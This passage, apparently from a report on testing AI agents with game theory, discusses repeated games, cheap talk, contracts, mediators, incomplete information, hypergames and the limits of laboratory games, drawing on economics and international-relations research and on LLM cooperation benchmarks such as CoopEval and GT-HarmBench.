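Impatience is unlikely to prevent cooperation between petrol stations. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, a station that changes its price 7,000 times a year has a δ of about 0.99999 from one price to the next. A known end date can prevent cooperation, at least in theory. If both agents know which round is the last, each does best to defect in it. Defecting in the round before then puts no later cooperation at risk, so each does best to defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

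### Too many equilibria

When δ is above the threshold, cooperation is an equilibrium, but so are many other patterns of play. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs possible in the game that give each player more than it could secure alone.

In the two-price market, an agent can guarantee itself 32 per round by always charging 4. Both agents charging 4 forever is an equilibrium, and so is both charging 6 forever if they are patient enough. Equilibria can also be lopsided. Suppose both charge 6 in three rounds out of four, and in the fourth the first agent charges 4 while the second stays at 6. The first averages 37 and the second 33. The second agent accepts being exploited every fourth round because protesting would leave it with 32 in every later round.

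A tester who replaces the single round with a repeated game therefore gives up a precise prediction that may be wrong for one that rules out very little. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole calling this "an embarrassment of riches". Repetition also makes scoring harder, since a model that charges 4 forever against a rival that does the same isn't making a mistake by the standard of equilibrium. The parties may also disagree about which equilibrium to play, and the political scientist James Fearon has argued that a longer future can make this kind of bargaining harder.

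### Retaliating on weak evidence

Grim requires each agent to know what its rival did, but sellers can give secret discounts and states can hide weapons programmes. Game theorists call it imperfect monitoring when players see only a signal of each other's actions, and that signal can be wrong.

Suppose the two agents can't see each other's prices and rely on a market report that both receive after every round. The report raises a false alarm with probability q when both charged 6, and it catches a real price cut with probability r. If both agents charge 4 forever after the first alarm, cooperation with these payoffs requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + r − 2q). A perfect report (q = 0, r = 1) gives the old threshold of 0.5. With q = 0.1, the threshold is 0.59 if r = 0.9 and 0.77 if r = 0.5. If r is no more than twice q, this strategy can't sustain cooperation, however patient the agents are.

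Noise lowers payoffs even above the threshold. With q = 0.1, the price war starts after ten rounds on average, even though nobody has cheated. The agents can't agree to ignore alarms, because cheating would then go unpunished. They can retaliate for a shorter time or wait for a second alarm, and people seem to do something like this. In one experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, the computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of one in eight. Players still managed to cooperate, and they tended to use strategies that delayed punishment or returned to cooperation afterwards.

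A test that uses a repeated game with perfect information can therefore miss an important difference between models. Two copies of a forgiving model may cooperate in every round, as may two copies of an unforgiving one, and the two pairs would behave differently only after a false alarm.

### How people play repeated games

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In the repeated versions, a random draw after each round decided whether the game went on. Subjects played several such games with the same payoffs, so they could learn. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a game.

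| Condition | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation can't be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Cooperation is risk dominant here if Grim is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play Grim or always defect. This requires δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S), which is 0.75 for the two sellers. Unlike the first threshold, this one depends on S, the payoff for cooperating alone. An agent should cooperate only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival plays Grim when δ = 0.6, but it needs to be only 20 per cent sure when δ = 0.9.

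The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but about half the subjects still defected when cooperation was an equilibrium, and cooperation rates varied a lot even among games where cooperation was risk dominant. Cooperation was high only when the payoffs and the expected length of the game made cooperating worthwhile even for a player with serious doubts about their partner.

The chance of another round affected cooperation much more once subjects had experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising this chance from about 10 to 90 per cent increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in a subject's first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. A language model that plays one repeated game and keeps no memory of it may be more like a beginner than an experienced player, although its training data probably included a good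 deal about the game.

They also found no robust evidence that altruism, patience, intelligence or psychological traits systematically affect cooperation in repeated games where it can be an equilibrium. People seem to cooperate mostly because it benefits them. If the same is true of AI agents, a one-round test of a model's kindness will be a poor guide to how it treats a rival it meets repeatedly.

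### The speed of reactions

The number of rounds matters partly because it determines how soon a player can respond. In the early 1990s, US airlines began using a computerised system that let them change fares quickly and watch each other's. The US Department of Justice concluded that this helped them keep prices high, at a cost to consumers of up to 2 billion dollars. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested the effect of speed in the laboratory by having pairs of students play 60-second Prisoner's Dilemmas. Some pairs made one choice, some made eight, and some could switch whenever they liked while their earnings accumulated.

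The median rate of mutual cooperation was 0 per cent with one choice, 25 per cent with eight, and 89 per cent in continuous time. In later sessions with between 2 and 60 choices per minute, cooperation rose almost linearly as the intervals between choices got shorter. Standard theory predicts defection throughout, because everybody knew when the minute would end. In continuous time, most players who defected waited until the last few seconds.

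Friedman and Oprea attribute this to how little a player can gain by defecting early. The median player responded to a defection within 0.62 seconds, about 1 per cent of the period, so a defector earned T only briefly. They also show that a player who keeps cooperating until the partner defects loses at most (T + P − R − S) times the reaction time as a share of the period. With their mildest payoffs, this maximum loss is 0.08 points out of a possible 10 in continuous time and 1 point with eight choices.

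Fast reactions also made the payoff table matter less. With eight choices, median cooperation was 75 per cent under the mildest payoffs and 0 under the harshest, compared with 93 and 81 per cent in continuous time. A modeller studying two pricing programs that respond to each other within minutes may spend a long time getting the four payoffs right, even though the speed of response has more influence on what the programs do. The effect of speed depends on how quickly a rival reacts compared with how long a cheater can profit, so a slow language model may still be fast enough in a market where customers take days to switch sellers.

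### Talk that binds nobody

Cheap talk means non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. It should make no difference in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between selfish players. If one player says "I will cooperate", each player still gets a higher payoff by defecting, whether or not the listener believes it.

In a Stag Hunt, a player who expects the partner to cooperate wants to cooperate too. If one player promises to cooperate and the other believes it, the first has a reason to keep the promise. Talk can then help both players choose the better of two equilibria.

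The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that the message may still be uninformative. In the Stag Hunt with prices of 2 and 6, an agent that intends to charge 2 earns 28 if its rival charges 6 and 20 if its rival charges 2. It wants the rival to charge 6 whatever it plans to charge itself, so it has a reason to promise 6 in either case. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), which tests this conjecture experimentally, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to play the efficient outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do". The objection applies whenever T > P, but not when T = P, because a defector that does equally well whatever its partner does has nothing to gain by lying.

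The experiments mostly go against Aumann. Agranov's survey *Communication in Games* reports that one-way messages about intended actions are highly effective in Stag Hunts where both players benefit equally from the better equilibrium, but much less effective where only one player gains from it. They have little or no effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as theory predicts. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2002) compared messages with information about what the other player had done in the previous round. In games where players had no reason to believe a message, seeing past actions worked better.

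Whether one or both players can send messages can matter as much as whether they can communicate at all. In one Battle of the Sexes experiment that Agranov reports, players matched 48 per cent of the time without messages, 55 per cent when both could announce their plans, and 95 per cent when only one could. If both players announce their own favourite, the messages don't settle which one they will choose. In Chicken, one-way messages helped much less, raising the share of pairs that reached an equilibrium from 48 to 53 per cent.

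People cooperate more in social dilemmas when they can communicate more richly. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, with an effect of 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that talking face to face raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute roughly 74 per cent of this increase to people judging whether their partner was the cooperative type and acting accordingly. AI agents that exchange text can't see each other's faces, and a model can write a warm message whatever it is about to do, so the smaller effect of written messages is probably the better guide to how communication would affect their cooperation.

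### Contracts and mediators

Contracts and mediators can change what a selfish player wants to do, because they attach consequences to actions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the players might sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2. T then falls to 1 and S rises to 2. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so cooperation is dominant.

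A mediator, in one common definition, is a third party that players can allow to choose for them. For example, a mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate get 2 each. A player who delegates while the other defects gets 1, the same as they would get by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better. This works without payments, but both players have to trust the mediator to act as announced.

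A mediator that only gives advice is much weaker. If it recommends cooperation in this game and one player follows the advice, the other still earns 3 by ignoring it and only 2 by following it.

### What language models do with these mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such mechanisms into four games and tested six language models on them. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers instructed every model to maximise its own points.

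In the repeated version, the same players had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round. In the reputation version, partners changed every round and each model saw its new partner's record. For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed the terms and voted on them. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

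| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The one-shot games were a poor guide to how much the six models would cooperate, and which would do well, under repetition, mediation and contracts. Five of the six defected almost every time in the one-shot games but often cooperated when they expected to meet again or could sign a contract. GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in most of the one-shot games. It earned the least of the six under repetition, mediation and contracts, partly because it often failed to delegate to a mediator when doing so was in its interest.

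Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium, although the mechanisms that rely on repeated meetings need a long enough future. They also note that everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under each mechanism, so theory alone is not enough to rank them. The weak results for reputation may matter more for shopping agents, which deal with many different stores, than for petrol stations, which face the same neighbours every day.

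Changing the chance of another round to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference to cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both values and the original favour cooperation, because the threshold for sustaining it in this game is 0.5 and it is risk dominant above 0.67. The result therefore does not show that the models ignore the chance of future rounds. A stronger test would include a value such as 0.3, where a selfish player should defect. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

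Tewolde and colleagues did not test cheap talk. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let four models exchange one-word messages before a Stag Hunt. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent. This agrees with the human results for Stag Hunts, though the models tested are now old.

Talk was less helpful in their public goods game, where players could pay to punish each other. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised both contributions and earnings. A test that counted only cooperative choices would have missed the fall in earnings at the lower multiplier.

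GT-HarmBench covers more mechanisms but only describes them to the models, without implementing them. Cobben and colleagues added descriptions of messages, contracts, penalties, side payments or a mediator to their scenarios, and ran six models on every scenario. Without any mechanism, the models reached the best joint outcome 62 per cent of the time. Contracts raised this by only 3 percentage points, while the mediator raised it by 31.

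This mediator recommends actions but doesn't change the payoffs, so it gives a selfish player in the Prisoner's Dilemma no new reason to cooperate. The gain in that game probably comes from the models following advice from a source described as trusted in the prompt. The mediators in *CoopEval* work differently, so the two results don't confirm each other.

In Chicken, two of the mechanisms increased mutual crashes, from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages. Cobben and colleagues explain that models often went straight after reading that the other party would swerve. Going straight would have worked if only one side had read this, but both sides read the same kind of assurance and acted on it. Chicken makes up a quarter of the scenarios, so the extra crashes could have lowered the overall score for contracts by as much as 8 points.

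An enforced contract requiring both drivers to swerve would make a crash impossible. The 38 per cent therefore measures how models respond to a description of a contract, and it doesn't show that enforceable contracts are dangerous. It could still be a realistic warning about agents that believe they have a deal when nothing enforces it. Testing an enforceable contract would require the program that runs the game to reject any move the contract forbids.

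## Treating payoffs as known

In a matrix game, both players can see every payoff, and the usual analysis assumes that each knows the other can too. German petrol stations can look up each other's prices within minutes, but not each other's costs or sales. Amazon has a better idea than Meta of what advertising and search are worth to Amazon, and vice versa. A tester who writes either conflict as a matrix has to fill in the payoffs, so the players know things that the real parties hide, guess at or get wrong.

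### Four kinds of ignorance

Ignorance about nature is the easiest kind to model. Suppose two pricing agents don't know whether demand will be strong or weak next month, and neither has a better forecast. Each can weight the two possible profits by their probabilities, and the averages fit in a single table. Harsanyi (1967) uses this averaging in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* to remove facts that no player knows. The averaging stops working once one agent gets a better forecast, because that agent then has private information, meaning facts that the other does not know.

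A party may also not know its own payoffs. This is likely for AI agents because they act for somebody else. For example, a purchasing agent may agree on a price that its managers then refuse to pay. Sometimes the other side knows more about a party's payoffs than the party does. A supplier may know that its parts wear out early, so a surprisingly low offer from it is a clue to what the deal is worth to the buyer.

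Game theorists have studied ignorance about the other side's payoffs more than other kinds of ignorance. The parties may also have different games in mind, for example because one of them has overlooked an option or is wrong about what the other wants. Averaging the payoffs in one table doesn't solve either problem.

### Player types

Harsanyi gives the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. A firm's best price depends on its rival's costs, on what the rival believes about the firm's costs, on what the rival thinks the firm believes, and so on without end. Harsanyi thought this regress was the main reason the theory of such games had made so little progress.

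The solution is to imagine that a lottery before the game assigns each firm a type, which covers its costs, its resources and what it knows about its rival. Each firm learns only its own type, but both know the odds of every combination of types. A firm that doesn't know its rival's payoffs is like a poker player who hasn't seen the opponent's cards, and game theorists already had methods for analysing such games. The same approach handles ignorance about the rival's options, because the modeller can treat an unavailable action as one with a terrible payoff.

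A strategy becomes a plan that assigns an action to each type. With two types and two actions, each firm has four plans, so the game still fits in a table. The table has sixteen cells, and the payoffs in each are averages over the lottery.

A simple matrix game assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs. That is a strong assumption for AI agents from rival companies, since a company has little reason to publish the instructions it gives its agent.

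### When two restrained sellers fight

In the invented market, two sellers that can charge only 2 or 6 are in a Stag Hunt, with R = 36, T = 28, P = 20 and S = 12. Each does best when both charge 6. Now suppose some companies have told their agents to put market share above everything else, so those agents always charge 2. A seller without that instruction can't tell whether the other seller has it.

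Let p be the chance that the rival charges 6.

- Charging 6 is worth 36p + 12(1 − p), or 12 + 24p.
- Charging 2 is worth 28p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 8p.

Charging 6 is at least as good if 16p ≥ 8, so a restrained seller should show restraint only if **p ≥ 1/2**.

If only 40 per cent of sellers are restrained, p can't be higher than 0.4. Even at 0.4, charging 6 is worth 21.6 and charging 2 is worth 23.2, so every seller charges 2. In 16 per cent of pairs both sellers are restrained, and they earn 20 each when they could have earned 36. Mutual restraint is always an equilibrium in a Stag Hunt with known payoffs, but here doubt about the rival's type removes it.

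Scholars of international relations call this problem the security dilemma or the spiral model. States arm because they fear each other, and each state's weapons make the other more afraid. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse it as a Stag Hunt in which each side may be a normal type or a bad type that always attacks. They show that peace requires trust on both sides. If everybody knows that one seller is restrained, but that seller thinks its rival probably isn't, the restrained seller charges 2. The rival expects this and charges 2 as well, even if it is also restrained.

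The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed much of the formal theory of trust, in which a player's trust is the probability it assigns to the other side being normal. In one of his models, the players meet twice and can use the first meeting to show their type. Suppose the two sellers play this game and weight both rounds equally. A restrained seller that charges 6 in the first round earns 12 + 24p. In the second, it earns 36 against a restrained rival and 20 against an aggressive one, for an expected total of 32 + 40p. If it charges 2 first, its rival takes it for an aggressive seller, and it earns 40 + 8p in total. The threshold for charging 6 first therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/4. This assumes that aggressive sellers never pretend to be restrained, but one that looks beyond the first round might well do so.

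Letting one seller move first also helps, though a matrix game allows neither remedy. If the second seller sees the first one's price and matches it when restrained, the first can count on only 20 from charging 2, so it should charge 6 if p is at least 1/3.

Researchers disagree about how often mistrust causes conflicts that nobody wanted. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Kydd concluded from a one-shot model that "tragic" conflicts between two normal states are probably a small share of the conflicts we observe. The example of the two sellers is consistent with this conclusion. If restrained sellers charge 6 whenever that is an equilibrium, price wars between two restrained sellers happen only when p is below 1/2, so these wars make up less than a quarter of all price wars.

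Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that the share can be much larger when the players meet repeatedly and sometimes misread each other. Two normal players eventually learn to trust each other if both see every misreading. If only one sees a misreading, the other doesn't know that its peaceful move looked hostile, and conflict can become permanent. Their result may be too pessimistic for patient players, because they assume that players care only about the current round and so never act peacefully just to build trust. Still, the result suggests that whether two AI agents can read the same log of their dealings could matter more than how often the log is wrong.

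### Why rational parties fight

Unlike the two sellers, states can usually negotiate, and war costs both sides something, so there should be a settlement that both prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they don't always find it. Suppose two states are dividing $100. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

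This range could disappear if each side were certain of winning. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should agree about the odds, so a disagreement has to come from private information. Leaders could share it and avoid the war, but Fearon argues that they also want a good deal, which gives them a motive to misrepresent what they know.

A variation on the $100 example shows how this leads to war. State A makes a single demand, and state B either accepts it or fights. Fighting costs B either $20 or $5, and only B knows which. B therefore accepts a share of $30 or more if its cost is high, but insists on at least $45 if its cost is low. If A demands $55 for itself, B always accepts. If A demands $70, B accepts only if its cost is high, and otherwise A can expect $30 from the war. If A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B's cost is high, it expects an average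 of $60 from demanding $70, so it makes that demand and war follows a quarter of the time. In those wars, A can expect $30 and B $45, although an even split would have given each $50.

B can't prevent this by telling A that its cost is low, because it would want A to believe that whether or not it was true. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state may have to do something costly to be believed, such as mobilising troops, which can itself raise the risk of war.

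Sometimes a state has reason to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work.

This cause of war disappears when both sides can see all the payoffs in the table. A modeller who knew B's cost would write one table for a cost of $20, where A would demand $70, and another for a cost of $5, where A would demand $55. B would accept in both cases. War happens because A doesn't know which table applies and can't find out by asking. A test that showed B's cost would therefore make this conflict look harmless. The same problem arises when purchasing agents haggle and each hides the most it would pay.

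A two-by-two table represents Fearon's other main cause, the inability to commit, well. Suppose a state that strikes first wins 75 per cent of the time, and fighting still costs each side $20. If the states split the $100 evenly, the payoffs are T = 55, R = 50, P = 30 and S = 5, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides prefer peace to war, but neither can trust the other not to attack, and no other split would remove the incentive to attack for both.

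A one-shot matrix game doesn't represent every commitment problem. A rising power may be unable to promise that it won't demand more once it is stronger, so its declining rival attacks now. Fearon considers wars of this kind more common than wars caused by the advantage of striking first. Modelling them takes at least two periods, with the balance of power changing between them.

Fearon doubts that a Stag Hunt alone explains many wars, since two states that only needed to coordinate could do so by talking. This seems right when both know they are in a Stag Hunt, but it is less convincing when either might be aggressive, because an aggressive player also gains from promising restraint and being believed.

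*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the $100 example, the same demand likewise leads to war in one case and peace in three. A tester would have to run such a conflict many times, with new hidden costs each time, to learn how often a model's bargaining ends in a fight.

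### When each side has its own table

In Harsanyi's games, the players have different information but share one view of what is possible and how likely it is. The theorist Peter Bennett dropped the assumption of a shared view. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, trace the term "hypergame" to Bennett's work in 1977. A hypergame consists of one game for each player, containing the parties, actions and preferences as that player sees them. A player may be wrong about any of these.

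Suppose both sellers have the Stag Hunt payoffs above, but each is sure that its rival's T is 40. In each seller's table, the rival gains by undercutting whatever the seller charges, so the seller's best reply is to charge 2. Both charge 2, each sees what it predicted, and neither has reason to revise its table. An outside observer might easily conclude that they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The players may also have different ideas of which actions are available. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, describe a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors is allowed. They compare it with a well-known analysis of the fall of France. Theorists use the term strategic surprise for an outcome that was missing from one side's version of the game.

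Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, show that any hypergame can be rewritten in Harsanyi's framework of player types. Bennett objected that this framework was unrealistic because real players don't work out probabilities for their opponents' preferences, as Brumley (2003) reports in *HYPANT*. That may be less true of a language model, since a developer can instruct it to estimate those probabilities, but the instruction won't help with an option that the model has not thought of.

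The nuclear arms race may have been a real case of mismatched tables. Researchers had often modelled it as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed the United States Senate and people standing in for the Soviet elite, and reviewed both countries' political declarations. Plous concluded that the superpowers were better described as being in a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side would most like both to disarm but believes the other would most like to be the only one armed. The evidence is weaker for the Soviet side, because the stand-ins may not have thought as Soviet leaders did. Politicians in any country also have reasons to say in a survey that they want peace.

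The difference affects which policy works. In a later experiment, reported in a 1987 article also titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous had people play against different strategies. Disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while continuing the status quo kept both groups competitive. This makes sense because a peaceful move corrects a mistaken belief in the first game but can be exploited in the second. A tester who gives both players a Prisoner's Dilemma table assumes there is no mistaken belief to correct.

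Hypergames also have commercial uses. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) applies them to decisions in the oil shipping business. But Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found that practical applications often simplify the theory. They list mismatches between AI agents' views among the subjects researchers have yet to explore.

### What full information removes from a test

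Leaving out the numbers isn't enough to make payoffs private. Many of GT-HarmBench's stories still rank the outcomes in words, so the model knows what the other party wants. It doesn't have to judge whether the other party is restrained or aggressive, and it has no reason to bluff, since the story already gives both sides' preferences.

The story that presents the game also includes the preferences of the agent's own side. In deployment, an agent told to "get a good deal" may not know whether its company would rather pay more or wait another month. One agent might ask, while another might guess and commit the company to the wrong deal. Both agents could give the same answer in a game where the payoffs are stated.

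A tester could check some of this without adding any actions, by giving a model only its own payoffs from the sellers' Stag Hunt and varying the stated chance that the rival will charge 6. A model that maximises its expected payoff should switch from 2 to 6 when that chance reaches one half. One that still charges 2 at 90 per cent would start needless price wars, and one that charges 6 at 10 per cent would be easy to exploit. The ordinary Stag Hunt doesn't state the chance, so a model that charges 2 there might be suspicious enough to do so even at 90 per cent, or it might just expect this particular rival to charge 2.

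A test that states the chance still leaves out part of the task, because a deployed agent has to estimate that chance from messages and past conduct while a rival may be trying to mislead it. A model could switch at exactly the right point in the test and still trust the wrong seller once deployed.

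## What experimental economics found about stylized games

Economists can check the prediction claim directly with people, by having someone play a game and then watching the same person in an ordinary situation. Most of this research uses social preference games, in which a player can give up money for somebody else's benefit. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one, but researchers have mostly worked with four others:

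- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other gets whatever the first one leaves.
- The ultimatum game adds a veto, so that neither player gets anything if the second refuses the split.
- In the trust game, the first player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to return.
- In the public goods game, several players pay into a fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally.

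People are fairly generous in these games. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, report that usually more than 60 per cent of players in dictator games give something, and that players in one-shot public goods games contribute about half their money. But Levitt and List doubt that people behave this way in markets, where successful traders don't share their profits with the traders who lost.

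### Money and moral cost

Levitt and List explain the gap with a simple model in which a person i gets two kinds of payoff from an action a:

**Uᵢ(a, v, n, s) = Mᵢ(a, v, n, s) + Wᵢ(a, v)**

W is the action's effect on the person's wealth, which depends on the stakes v. M is the moral payoff, which is negative if the action feels wrong. M falls as the action does more harm to others, as the social norm n against it gets stronger, and as scrutiny s increases. Higher stakes affect both terms, but Levitt and List expect wealth to usually outweigh morality as the stakes rise.

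The moral term can change which game a person is playing, even when the payoffs on the screen stay the same. Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma pays $3, $2, $1 and $0 for T, R, P and S, and a player feels bad about defecting against someone who cooperates. If the player would pay $0.60 to avoid that feeling, T is worth $2.40 to them and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. With an experimenter watching, the player might pay $1.50 to avoid it. T is then worth $1.50, which is less than R, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

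If we know how the laboratory differs from the outside world, Levitt and List's model predicts which way a laboratory result will be wrong. For example, people should be more generous in the laboratory if they are under more scrutiny there. Without that knowledge, the model could fit almost any result with some combination of norms and scrutiny. Levitt and List themselves present it as a way to organise the evidence.

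### What changes in the laboratory

List's experiments with sports-card dealers provide evidence on how scrutiny affects behavior. In a standard laboratory game, dealers gave better quality to buyers who offered more money, although the rules didn't oblige them to. They did the same when they sold real cards there and a professional graded the cards afterwards. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, without telling the dealers about the experiment. These dealers gave good quality only when their reputation was at stake. If a buyer couldn't have the card graded, or was unlikely to return, there was little relationship between price and quality.

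Anonymity matters for a similar reason. In one dictator game that Levitt and List describe, 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3 out of $10. When the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 gave that much. Levitt and List add that two later studies cast doubt on this result.

People also bring habits into the laboratory that the experimenter can't remove. Researchers ran the same games in 15 small communities around the world and found very different behaviour. The Orma of Kenya recognised the public goods game as a version of the *harambee*, a collection that households make for a new school or road, and gave generously. Levitt and List point out that most dealings in ordinary life are repeated, so subjects may treat a one-shot game as if they would meet the other players again, and an experimenter could mistake their concern about reputation for kindness.

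The evidence on stakes is mixed. Raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40 to 20 per cent, but another study found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. The length of the task may matter more. Workers who received a gift from their employer worked considerably harder for the first few hours but no harder than other workers over the following days, so a one-hour laboratory experiment would have detected only the initial increase.

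Laboratory participants are also volunteers. Some card dealers turned down List's invitation to the laboratory and later took part in the card-show experiment without knowing it. They treated buyers somewhat worse than the dealers who had accepted, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

Laboratory games can also understate how kind people are. People may behave better in front of their children or on television than in front of an experimenter, and Levitt and List expect a great deal of altruism between friends and relatives, whom laboratory games usually leave out. They also cite a Costa Rican study by Fehr and List in which chief executives were more trusting than students, which could mean that executives are more trusting in general or that the sums were trivial to them.

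### A new name and an extra option

Changing only the name of a game can change how people play it. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students play a Prisoner's Dilemma for several rounds. Half of them heard it called the Wall Street Game and the other half heard it called the Community Game, with the same payoffs. About a third of the Wall Street group cooperated in the first round, compared with about two thirds of the Community group.

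The researchers had also asked people who knew the students to nominate likely cooperators and likely defectors. These nominations did not predict who cooperated, so the game's name was a better predictor of a player's choice than the player's reputation. The nominators also greatly underestimated the name's effect. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, gave similar results.

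The game's name may change how bad it feels to defect, which is the moral term in Levitt and List's model. It may also change what players expect from their partners, since someone who would cooperate if their partner did has good reason to be wary in a game named after Wall Street. Both players heard the same name, so the first-round choices alone can't separate these effects.

The other experiment used a dictator game, in which the second player does nothing, so expectations can't explain its results. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), List gave both players $5 and gave the dictator another $5 to divide. About 70 per cent of dictators passed on some of it. In a second version, dictators could give as before or take $1 from the other player, and only about 35 per cent gave anything. When they could take up to $5, about 10 per cent gave anything.

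Every dictator who gave money in the first version could have given the same amount in the others. But giving nothing is the least generous choice in the first version, while in the last it means passing up $5 the dictator could have taken. Levitt and List argue that ordinary life usually offers the chance to take as well as give. They also cite an experiment in which many people paid to avoid playing the dictator game, and so avoid having to share.

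This is a further problem beyond the one with the pricing agents, where dropping prices from the menu changed the payoffs and so the game. Here the menu changes what people do even though the payoffs for giving stay exactly the same. A tester who offers a model only "cooperate" and "defect" is therefore also choosing which action looks mean.

### The same people in games and outside

These experiments show that results change with the setting, but a game might still rank people correctly. If everyone gives twice as much in the laboratory as outside it, the most generous person in the laboratory is also the most generous outside it. To test whether the ranking holds, researchers have to observe the same people in both settings.

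In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) studied 363 people at the London School of Economics. Each person came to the laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day, they filled in a questionnaire about how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's bags. On the second, they played seven one-shot games: two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public goods game. They never played with the same partner twice, and one game, picked at random, determined their pay.

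The third day's task had nothing to do with generosity. At the end, each participant received £30 in notes and small coins, and they left one at a time, about three minutes apart. Outside, a research assistant approached each of them with one of five requests.

| Request | People | Share who agreed or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
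| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared eight decisions from the games with each of the five responses, and with a sixth measure that combined the three requests for money. Only one of the 48 correlations was significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. It was a correlation of 0.54 between the amount a person sent in the trust game and their gift to the children's charity, which the researchers think was probably a fluke. Decisions in the games correlated little better with the questionnaire, where no correlation exceeded 0.2.

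People tended to make similar choices across the games. Most of the correlations between game decisions were significant, and six were above 0.4. The games therefore measured something about the players, but the results did little to predict who would lend a phone.

The study is better at ruling out strong relationships than weak ones. Each person faced only one of the five requests, so a correlation with a single request uses data from at most 44 to 73 people, depending on the request. For four of the eight game decisions, the number is about half that, because only half of the participants made each of those decisions. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would reach significance only about one time in six.

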